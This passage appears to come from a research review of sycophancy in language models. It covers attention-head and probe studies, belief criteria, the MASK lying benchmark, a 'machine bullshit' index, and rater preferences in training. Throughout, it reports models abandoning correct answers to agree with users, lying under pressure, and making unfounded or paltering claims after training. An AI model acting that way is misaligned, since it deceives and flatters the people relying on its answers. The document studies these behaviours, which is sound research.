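Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time and found two groups. Before layer 17, a small set of *opinion heads* affected the answer in the opinion run but had little effect in the label-swapped run. From layer 17 on, *answer retrieval heads* affected the answer in both runs, and their effects in the two runs had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.26 for the early heads.

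The researchers trained probes on the output of the highest-ranked heads in each group to predict which option was right and which one the user had named. The table shows which of these the probes could decode clearly.

| | Neutral run | Opinion run |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | Neither | The user's answer |
| Answer retrieval heads | The right answer | The user's answer |

This is the best evidence against premise 1. On questions whose answers the model demonstrably knew, the heads that carried the right answer in the neutral run carried the user's answer in the opinion run. In the opinion run, these heads don't seem to have held the right answer for a later component to cancel.

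The opinion heads may not carry the content of the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on open-ended trivia questions by moving a head's output from one question to an unrelated one. Moving a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely as a response to the second question, but moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. They conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference, something like "the option the user named", which later heads resolve by attending to the prompt.

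The reference doesn't depend on a particular wording. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama stayed in the top ten when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer, and when the user only described the answer, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The heads also failed a standard test for *induction heads*, which copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt.

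When the researchers set the output of a single opinion head in Llama to zero, accuracy in the opinion run rose by up to 44 percentage points, while accuracy in the neutral run fell by at most 6. Removing a few heads together eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement. The effect was spread across more heads in the other two models, Mistral and Gemma, where removing one head raised accuracy by at most 16 and 18 points, respectively.

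The ablation also helps defenders of premise 1. Unlike a patch, setting a head to zero adds no information about the question, so the recovered answers must have come from the rest of the model's computation in the opinion run. The user's opinion therefore doesn't destroy the information the model needs to answer correctly. This shows that the model could still have retrieved the right answer, but not that it did so without the ablation.

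Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with its base model, the version before the training that turned it into an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both models, while the effects of the assistant's strongest opinion heads were more than twice as large as in the base model. Training therefore seems to have strengthened the influence of opinions without changing how the model retrieves answers. Similarly, Pandey's retraining experiments suggested that training could weaken agreement without changing the error signal.

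### The same kind of rerouting under persuasion

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar mechanism with longer persuasive passages. Their multiple-choice prompts placed an argument for a wrong option before the answer choices. Their patching experiments used only questions that four models had answered correctly without the passage and on which the persuasion worked. In Llama-3, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins at the same layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

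This head mostly copies from the option it attends to, so its output falls into one of four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's, and when persuasion failed, it stayed where it was. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence against a general loss of knowledge or a gradual rise in uncertainty. It also counts against the idea that the head's output contains a weakened version of the right answer.

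The two studies differ on where the redirection happens. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at that earlier position. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, most of the opinion's effect passes through the last position, so the opinion changes the query. Sun and colleagues find that persuasive text changes a feature at the positions of the answer options, which changes the keys.

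This difference matters for premise 1. If only the query changes, the model may still mark helium as the right answer at helium's position but fail to attend to that position. If the keys change, at least one of the signals that would have led the model to helium has moved to hydrogen. Sun and colleagues found that each option's position carries a code from which the head copies, but the code identifies the option and doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

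### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

The retrieval account does not cover users who express doubt without naming another answer, for example by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", because there is no option for a reference to point to. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of doubt on questions the models had answered correctly. Llama abandoned its answer on 38.6% of them, Mistral on 10.7%, and Gemma on only 0.8%, which was too few to analyze Gemma's heads.

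In Llama, only four of the ten most influential early heads after the user's objection were also in the top ten when the user proposed an answer. Some of the others had previously worked against the user's answer but now helped change the model's answer. Replacing the output of one of these heads with its output from before the objection moved the model back towards its original answer. Probes could also read the original, correct answer from several of these heads after the objection.

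Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads represent the correct answer in order to suppress it. If they are right, this is close to what premise 1 requires, because the correct answer is present in the run that gives the wrong one, and the components that carry the correct answer help produce the error.

But the probe results don't show whether the heads carry the right answer or the model's previous answer, because the experiment included only conversations in which the first answer was right. A head that steers the model away from its previous answer would give the same results. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could insert a wrong first answer as the model's turn and then express the same doubt. If the heads still carried the right answer, that would be much stronger evidence for premise 1.

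In a conversation with several turns, the user's objection can't change anything the model computed before it, because attention heads only move information forwards. The activations that produced the first, correct answer are still there when the model writes the second, and later positions can read from them. In this sense, the right answer is always present, just as it is in the transcript. But its presence isn't enough to make the second answer a misreport, because it would also be present if the model had honestly changed its mind.

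Genadi and colleagues studied the same kind of doubt in two small models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its initially correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7%. They trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish replies that abandoned the original answer from replies that kept it. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, especially the user's doubt and the model's own apology. The 32 heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly.

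Steering the most informative heads away from sycophancy lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier research made both its first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing correct answers. The two directions pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of −0.22 across the heads.

These results suggest that knowing the facts and withstanding doubt depend on largely separate mechanisms. They don't show whether the correct answer was still represented when the model gave it up. The probes may have learned partly from wording, since the model often began with phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" when it gave in. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as a correlation, not a full explanation of the model's decisions.

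### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

The experiments so far look for the right answer across layers, usually just before the model replies. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, so the right answer can appear and disappear over many sentences. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied this in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that agreement with the user builds gradually as the model writes.

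The preprint, Duszenko (2026), gives an example. A user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events are typical at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, which the model's probabilities favour at first. In the fifth sentence of its reasoning, the model mentions the destroyed village and the probabilities shift towards the user's suggestion. The logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the suggested answer's falls from 5.4 to −2.4.

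To find such turning points systematically, the study used science questions that each model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. For each sentence $s_k$ in a chain of thought, the model completed the reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the difference in accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = A(s_{1:k-1}) - A(s_{1:k})$$

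where $A$ is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If accuracy were 80% before a sentence and 20% after it (invented figures), the importance would be 0.6. The study calls a sentence a *sycophantic anchor* if its importance is at least 0.5. It also counts sentences that raise accuracy by at least 0.5, as anchors for correct reasoning.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, 87% of the chains of thought that ended in agreement with the user contained at least one such high-importance sentence. Accuracy can change by 50 percentage points only if it is at least 50% before or after the sentence, so most of these chains passed through a point from which the model would still have reached the right answer at least half the time.

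However, the number of anchors raises a doubt about the labels. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but the published percentages imply that only about 140 of the 509 chains contained any high-importance sentence, which works out to roughly ten anchors in each of those chains. Accuracy would have to drop by at least half about ten times in a single chain and recover between drops, which is possible but hard to reconcile with a gradual build-up.

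At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, probes for sycophantic anchors were 55% to 68% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. By the anchor, accuracy had risen to between 73% and 78%. The prompt alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model will answer sycophantically, although accuracy of up to 68% is consistent with some early bias.

This is evidence that the right answer can be available in a run that ends in a wrong one, as premise 1 requires. But the model may no longer favour the right answer by the time it responds. The most common kind of anchor, at 41%, was a plausible but incorrect argument. If a model writes such an argument and follows it to a wrong answer, that answer may match what the model represents as correct at that point.

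Duszenko hypothesizes that the model actively suppresses its knowledge of the right answer, but doesn't test this with an intervention. The probes also don't always detect anything beyond the text itself. With a lower threshold for anchors, a classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probe in one model and better in another (75.9% against 67.2%). In the Llama model, the probe was clearly better (91.9% against 76.7%).

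### Comparing the two accounts

Chen and colleagues criticise how Pandey found the heads that respond to a user's mistake. Pandey's sycophancy prompts all contain an opinion, right or wrong, so comparing them removes what the opinions have in common and leaves what distinguishes false ones from true ones. They infer that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and don't carry the opinion. This is a good reason to prefer Chen and colleagues' account of how an opinion affects the answer.

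For premise 1, though, a signal about truth is what matters, and Chen and colleagues' method could easily have missed one. Suppose a head detects that the user is wrong and reduces agreement, as Pandey's heads seem to do in Gemma-2-2B. Replacing its output with its output from the neutral run, which contains no user claim to reject, would make the model agree more. The head would get a negative score, but Chen and colleagues selected the heads with the highest positive scores. Their probes also tested for the identity of an answer, not for whether the user's claim was false. A model could therefore contain both opinion heads that redirect retrieval and other heads that detect the error.

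This reply has limits. Pandey's heads promoted agreement in Qwen3-8B, so they don't play the same role in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested, Pandey's own patching found that only three of the top 15 heads for agreeing with a mistaken user were also among the top 15 for judging a statement.

The two studies also use different prompts. Pandey's prompt ends with "Am I correct?", so the model has to judge the user's claim. Chen and colleagues ask for an answer letter, which the model can give without judging the claim. Each account may be right about its own type of prompt.

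Even if both are right, an error signal would not supply the right answer. Knowing that the answer isn't hydrogen leaves three options in a four-choice question and many more in an open one. A model could also reject a claim because its words rarely occur together, without having an alternative answer.

Chen and colleagues' failure to find the right answer isn't conclusive either. The logit lens has a known blind spot, and their probes covered only the highest-ranked heads at the last position, after reducing each head's output to ten dimensions. The right answer could be in another component, or at another position to which the retrieval heads didn't attend. The ablation makes the second possibility plausible, because the model often answered correctly once the opinion heads were removed.

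The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as representing an answer. On a weak reading of premise 1, the model only has to mark helium as correct somewhere in the prompt, even if nothing uses that mark. The comparison with a misreport requires more. An applicant who claims never to be late is misreporting if they remember being late last Tuesday, but not if the only record of it is in a diary they didn't open.

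An experiment could test both accounts on the same questions, using only those that passed the knowledge screen. The user's opinion would come before the question, so that it could affect how the model processes each option. In the unaltered opinion runs, one probe would test for an error signal and another for the right answer, both at the answer options and at the last position. The researchers would train both probes on neutral material and report the runs in which the model adopted the user's answer separately from those in which it didn't. With four options, the right-answer probe would have to be correct clearly more than a third of the time, because it could reach a third just by ruling out the user's answer and guessing among the rest.

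Premise 1 would have strong support if the probe found the right answer at the last position in runs where the model gave in, and if removing that signal changed how the model answered. If the probe found the right answer only at the option's own position, the model would have had the answer available without retrieving it. Finding only an error signal would support Pandey's claim that the model registers the mistake, but not premise 1 as worded. If both probes worked in runs where the model resisted but neither worked in runs where it gave in, blind agreement would be the better description.

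## The view that an internal truth signal is not yet a belief

Even if a probe found the right answer in runs where a model gave in to the user, that would not show that the model believed the answer. An internal pattern can differ between true and false sentences for many reasons, and if the model has no belief, its answer cannot misreport one.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which comes in degrees. They reject some critics' objection that a system trained only to predict text can't know anything, because the goal of training doesn't settle how a system reaches it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in the process. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that current models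 may contain nothing that meets the conditions, in which case they think attributing beliefs to those models would not be helpful.

### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Suitable test items are statements like "Paris is the capital of France" rather than "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well.

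A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. It might be detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether the statement is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that scored above 80% on common facts in a dataset without negated sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

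The signals in the sycophancy studies do fairly well on accuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions separated true from false agreement almost perfectly. Pandey's probes carried over from mistaken users to false statements fairly well in three models, but only weakly in a fourth (AUROC 0.61).

However, one of Pandey's checks suggests that the signal isn't specific to truth. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, on Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 100 top features for the sycophancy task, 41 were also among the top 100 for the true/false task, and 24 were among the top 100 for judging whether film reviews were positive. Less than one would be expected by chance in each case. Pandey describes the shared machinery as "evaluation-general", so the signal that separates wrong claims from right ones may partly reflect a broader distinction between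 favourable and unfavourable.

Coherence requires the signal to follow the meaning of a sentence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a denial should get the opposite reading from the claim it denies. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model would not represent both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true.

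The sycophancy studies hardly test coherence. Vennemeyer and colleagues' screen includes paraphrases, but it checks the model's answers, not the internal signal. In Pandey's sycophancy prompts, the user always proposes an answer and asks "Am I correct?" It would be useful to add prompts in which the user denies the right answer. A user who believes that the capital of Australia is not Canberra is as wrong as one who believes it is Sydney, so an error signal should respond to both. The direction Pandey found runs from words such as "none" to words such as "yes", so it might respond to the denial itself.

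### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

Uniformity means that the same representation, decoded in the same way, should work across subjects. A probe that works for statements about the relative size of numbers should also work for statements about the locations of cities. Otherwise researchers couldn't use it to find out what a model believes in a new domain. For sycophancy, a probe trained on ordinary statements should detect the falsehoods a model produces to agree with a user.

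Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on five types of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. To collect sycophantic answers, they asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again with an invented expert's biography and that expert's answer added to the prompt. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, which happened 8.5% of the time. For the matching honest reply, the prompt had the same expert give the model's original answer.

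The sycophantic examples therefore come only from runs in which the model gave in, and the probes use activations from the model's own reply. Neither was true of Pandey's main measurements.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type of statement and also worked well on the other four. The probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, barely better than guessing. The results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

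This result is a problem for premise 1. If the model represented its sycophantic answer as false in the way it represents "Berlin is the capital of France" as false, the probes should have separated the two groups. The result fits better with Chen and colleagues' account, in which the opinion changes which answer the model retrieves. The experts' opinions may also have changed the model's belief, since it deferred to them less often when it had been confident. In that case, it would not have represented its new answer as false.

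But a probe trained directly on the sycophantic replies separated them from the honest ones almost perfectly, so the activations differ. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat models represent when they are being sycophantic. However, the expert agreed with the model's first answer in the honest runs and contradicted it in the sycophantic runs. The probe could be detecting this conflict, or the uncertainty it causes, even if nothing in the model marks the reply as false.

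Training seems to have widened the gap between sycophantic answers and other falsehoods. In a comparison without the ethical statements, truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the model with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 8 billion. Two Qwen models showed the same shift only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

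Ying and colleagues don't conclude that a general truth direction is missing. When they trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. They propose that models contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture. They also found that the usual cosine is a poor guide to whether a probe will carry over. It treats all dimensions alike, although activations vary along only a few. Their alternative gives more weight to the dimensions that vary:

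$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So the low cosine that Genadi and colleagues reported between truth and sycophancy is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

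The jointly trained probe only partly satisfies uniformity. The condition is meant to ensure that a probe can read beliefs in cases without labelled examples, but this one needed labelled sycophantic answers to recognise them. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

Pandey tries to reconcile these results with the successful transfer in the twelve-model study by suggesting that a probe fitted to the full residual stream learns much that is specific to its training task, while a difference of averages captures only what the tasks share. Two details count against this explanation. Pandey's successful probe was also a logistic regression fitted to the residual stream, the kind of probe to which Pandey attributes the failure. Ying and colleagues also tried probe designs from earlier studies, including a difference of averages, and none detected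 the sycophantic answers.

The two studies more likely measured different things, because Pandey's labels record whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues' labels record whether the model gave in. Both results could be true if the error signal is missing when a model gives in.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

A signal can also be uniform without being about truth. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compared two kinds of conversation. In the factual kind, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user pushes back. In the opinion kind, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant stays neutral and the user pushes back. The model under study then writes the next reply. For each kind, the researchers trained probes on activations at the end of that reply to tell whether the model had given in or held firm, using 500 examples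 of each outcome. The table shows each probe's AUROC on its own kind of conversation and on the other kind.

| Model | Training data | Tested on the same kind | Tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Steering showed the same pattern. In Gemma, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either vector could change either kind of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. Llama's factual sycophancy changed by 22 percentage points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector. Its opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector.

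So Gemma largely uses one representation for both facts and opinions, while Llama has two that are more distinct. Gemma's can hardly be an error signal, because opinions have no right answer. A factual probe that scores 0.91 on opinions must mostly be detecting something else, such as backing down. Llama could have a component specific to facts, but the probes may also have picked up differences in wording between the two datasets. The researchers think such differences probably remain despite their controls.

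### Whether the model uses the signal as a belief

The condition of use requires the model to act on the representation as one would act on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If the model represents umbrellas as keeping people dry, it should choose the umbrella. If researchers then shift that representation towards falsehood, it should choose something else, perhaps the newspaper.

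Ablation and steering show that the signals in the sycophancy studies affect agreement, but a belief should affect more than agreement. One of its most obvious uses is judging whether a statement is true, yet Gemma-2-2B did this just as well after Pandey silenced the shared heads.

A direction can also do well on uniformity but poorly on use. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions increased the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general truth direction reduced it by 0.07, and steering along the sycophancy-specific direction reduced it even more. The effects are small, but the direction that best meets uniformity did worse on use than most of the others. Ying and colleagues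 suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

Successful steering also does not show how the model produces the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which compares three modes of sycophancy, found that injecting a few directions recovered nearly all of one mode's behaviour, although no attention head was dedicated to that mode.

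### Whose truth a probe reads

Text contains many speakers who believe different things, and a model has to track those beliefs to predict what each speaker will say next. A truth probe may therefore be detecting what some speaker believes. In an opinion run, that speaker could be the user or the assistant character that the model is writing.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined methods that look for a model's knowledge without labelled examples. The leading method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, as probabilities would. If "Paris is in France" scores 0.9, its negation should score about 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can meet this requirement. One such feature is whether a professor in the text would agree with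 the statement, since a consistent professor accepts either a statement or its negation but not both. In their experiments, the methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Labels help only if the training data includes cases where the speakers disagree with the facts. Ying and colleagues created such a case by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then labelling true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. With these reversed labels, a probe that detected literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that detected compliance with the instruction should have scored near 1. Their truth probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither prediction, so the role seems to have changed what the probes detected.

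The signal can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying prewritten conversations to a Gemma model and reading a factuality direction as they progressed. One conversation was about consciousness, and another was about chakras and ended with the assistant describing itself as a god. The readings stayed roughly the same for generic questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

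If the same reversal occurred while a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, a probe would show the model representing the user's claim as true. The model might have changed its mind, in which case its answer would be an honest mistake. Or the direction might track what is true within the role the model is playing, which would leave open whether the model also represents the facts somewhere else. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require beliefs to be stable over time, though they suggest it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. The same ambiguity affects truth classifiers applied to a model's statements about itself.

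### Belief as the answer given without pressure

Defining belief through behaviour avoids these difficulties. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is then a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to be accepted as true.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times without pressure and, if the answer is yes or no, add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief expressed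 in the neutral answers. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. If the model avoids a clear claim under pressure, it counts as evasive. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

Among the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples, 26.6%, and Grok 2 in the largest, 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

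The honesty score published in *The MASK Benchmark* is one minus the share of lies, which favours evasive models. A model that was honest in 30% of cases, lied in 30% and evaded in 40% would score 70%. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader proposed comparing only honest answers with lies.

On this definition, sycophantic agreement easily counts as a misreport, because the model's answer in the opinion run contradicts the belief measured in the neutral run. No probe is necessary. But Ren and colleagues also avoid pressure prompts that might change what the model believes, such as one that begins "new evidence suggests". A user who claims a doctorate and names an answer may well change the model's belief too, so many sycophancy prompts would not qualify. The definition also can't support premise 1, because it takes the belief from a separate run.

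Ren and colleagues add that models admitted to lying when asked afterwards. This shows that a model can recognise the falsehood when it rereads its answer, but not that it represented the answer as false while writing it.

### Indifference to the truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to depart from it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted lying with bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply this idea to language models and count sycophancy as one form of it. They measure indifference with an index,

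$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in multiple-choice form, $y$ is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The table works through four statements with invented numbers.

| Model's belief $p$ | Sincere model claims | Systematic liar claims | Indifferent model claims |
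|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | False | True |
| 0.9 | True | False | False |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| 0.1 | False | True | False |
| **Correlation** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Index** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Liang and colleagues tested how training affects indifference by having models advise shoppers on products and controlling what information the models had about a feature the shopper wanted. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the product had the feature.

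| What the model knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues found that the model's multiple-choice beliefs had held up much better than its claims, and concluded that it had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. The model was only partly indifferent, because it still made the claim 30 percentage points less often when the feature was missing than when it was present. A fully indifferent model would have made the claim equally often in all three cases.

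The index cannot show that a sycophantic model has stopped representing the truth. A model that sides with every user could make the same claims as the indifferent model in the first table, if users are right half the time. Its beliefs would be as clear as the sincere model's, yet its index would be 1. A job applicant engaged in impression management, who claims every desirable trait and remembers each time whether the claim is true, could also score close to 1. A high index is therefore compatible with impression management, which the indifference account is supposed to replace.

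A model that is indifferent to the truth can still misreport. The claims about missing features would be misreports if the model still represented the feature as missing when it made them. If the model knew nothing either way, its claim was unfounded rather than a misreport about the product, because it contradicted nothing the model knew.

Training also made the model more prone to what Liang and colleagues call paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true. Their example is an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Paltering isn't a misreport on this definition, and MASK doesn't count it as lying either. A model that replies "I was designed to be honest" when asked whether it is honest could also be paltering.

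## Whether sycophantic answers are aimed at the user

Premise 2 is that a sycophantic model departs from the right answer because of what the user appears to want. The rival explanation is that a model becomes more likely to give any answer suggested in the prompt, whoever suggests it.

### What human raters reward

The original case for premise 2 is that companies train assistants on human judgments about which of two replies is better, so if raters like agreement, models should learn to agree. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such judgments. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability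 of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

They then examined the preference model for Claude 2, which scores replies during training in place of human raters. On 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

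These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. A rater who prefers a convincing falsehood about someone else's mistake has been fooled without being flattered, so that preference would teach a model to persuade but not necessarily to please. Sycophancy was also present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that earlier stages of training contribute to it.

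*From Preference Data to Personalization* repeated the analysis on three datasets, this time accounting for whether the user was right. It measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People may reward agreement more when the mistake is their own, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

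Automated judges can have a similar effect. The same study trained a small Llama model against AI judges, using instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Emphasising them produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

Even if training rewarded agreement because it pleased people, the model might have learned a simpler rule, such as choosing whichever answer the prompt names, which would have earned much of the same reward. Determining whether the model learned such a rule or learned to please the user requires experiments on the trained model.

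### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang and colleagues showed seven models the same wrong answer in two forms. In one, the user described their own expertise and gave the answer as something "I believe". In the other, the prompt described someone else and gave the answer as something "they believe". The first four columns of figures show how often each model chose the wrong answer. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often a model was right when it didn't follow a user who claimed advanced expertise.

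| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced | Right when not following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% | 74% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% | 69% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% | 34% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% | 32% |
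| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 31% |

Every model agreed more with opinions stated with "I" than with "they". The average difference is about 16 points when the intermediate level of expertise is included, somewhat more than the 13.6 points that Wang and colleagues report. A model that only copied the letter in the prompt would have shown no difference. Chen and colleagues also found that opinions that describe the answer without giving its letter work through the same attention heads, which copying can't easily explain.

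But the last three models make it hard to attribute the difference to a wish to please the user. OPT, Pythia and Falcon are base models, with no assistant training. When they didn't choose the user's option, they were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing among the other three options would give. So there is no sign that they knew the right answer when they agreed with the user's wrong one. The gap between "I" and "they" was still almost the same in these models as in the other four, at about 16 points on average. A base model continues a text, and the person who wrote "I believe the right answer is B" could well be the one filling in the answer. In that case, choosing B would keep the text consistent and wouldn't show an attempt to please anyone.

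In the four trained models, the effect of expertise depended on whether the person was the user or someone else. All four agreed more with a third party who was an expert than with one who was a beginner, by 6 to 11 points, but slightly less with a user who claimed expertise than with a beginner. Llama, for example, agreed with a third party 35% of the time if that person was an expert and 24% if they were a beginner. When the person was the user, the rates were 46% for an expert and 49% for a beginner.

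Wang and colleagues conclude that expertise has a negligible effect, changing agreement by at most 4.4 points for any model. This is roughly right for the "I" prompts, although their figures show a range of 7.2 points for Pythia. They suggest that the models don't represent the user's expertise, because the average activations for the three levels point in nearly the same direction. But the "they" results show that wording about expertise can affect the answer.

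This pattern is the best support for premise 2 in their experiments. The trained models seem to give a third party's opinion more weight when that person knows the subject, but to give the user's opinion about the same weight whether or not the user knows it. If the user's opinion mattered only as evidence, the user's expertise should matter too. However, the models are small, the questions did not pass a knowledge screen, and the descriptions of beginners and experts differed in more than expertise.

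### Doctors, verified sources and better arguments

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that wrong hints lowered models' accuracy much more when they were attributed to experts. They tested three models on medical licensing questions that each had answered correctly without a hint. After the answer options, they added a line such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", changing the person's rank but keeping the same wrong answer. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect weakened with each step down in rank, and a first-year medical student's hint had almost no effect.

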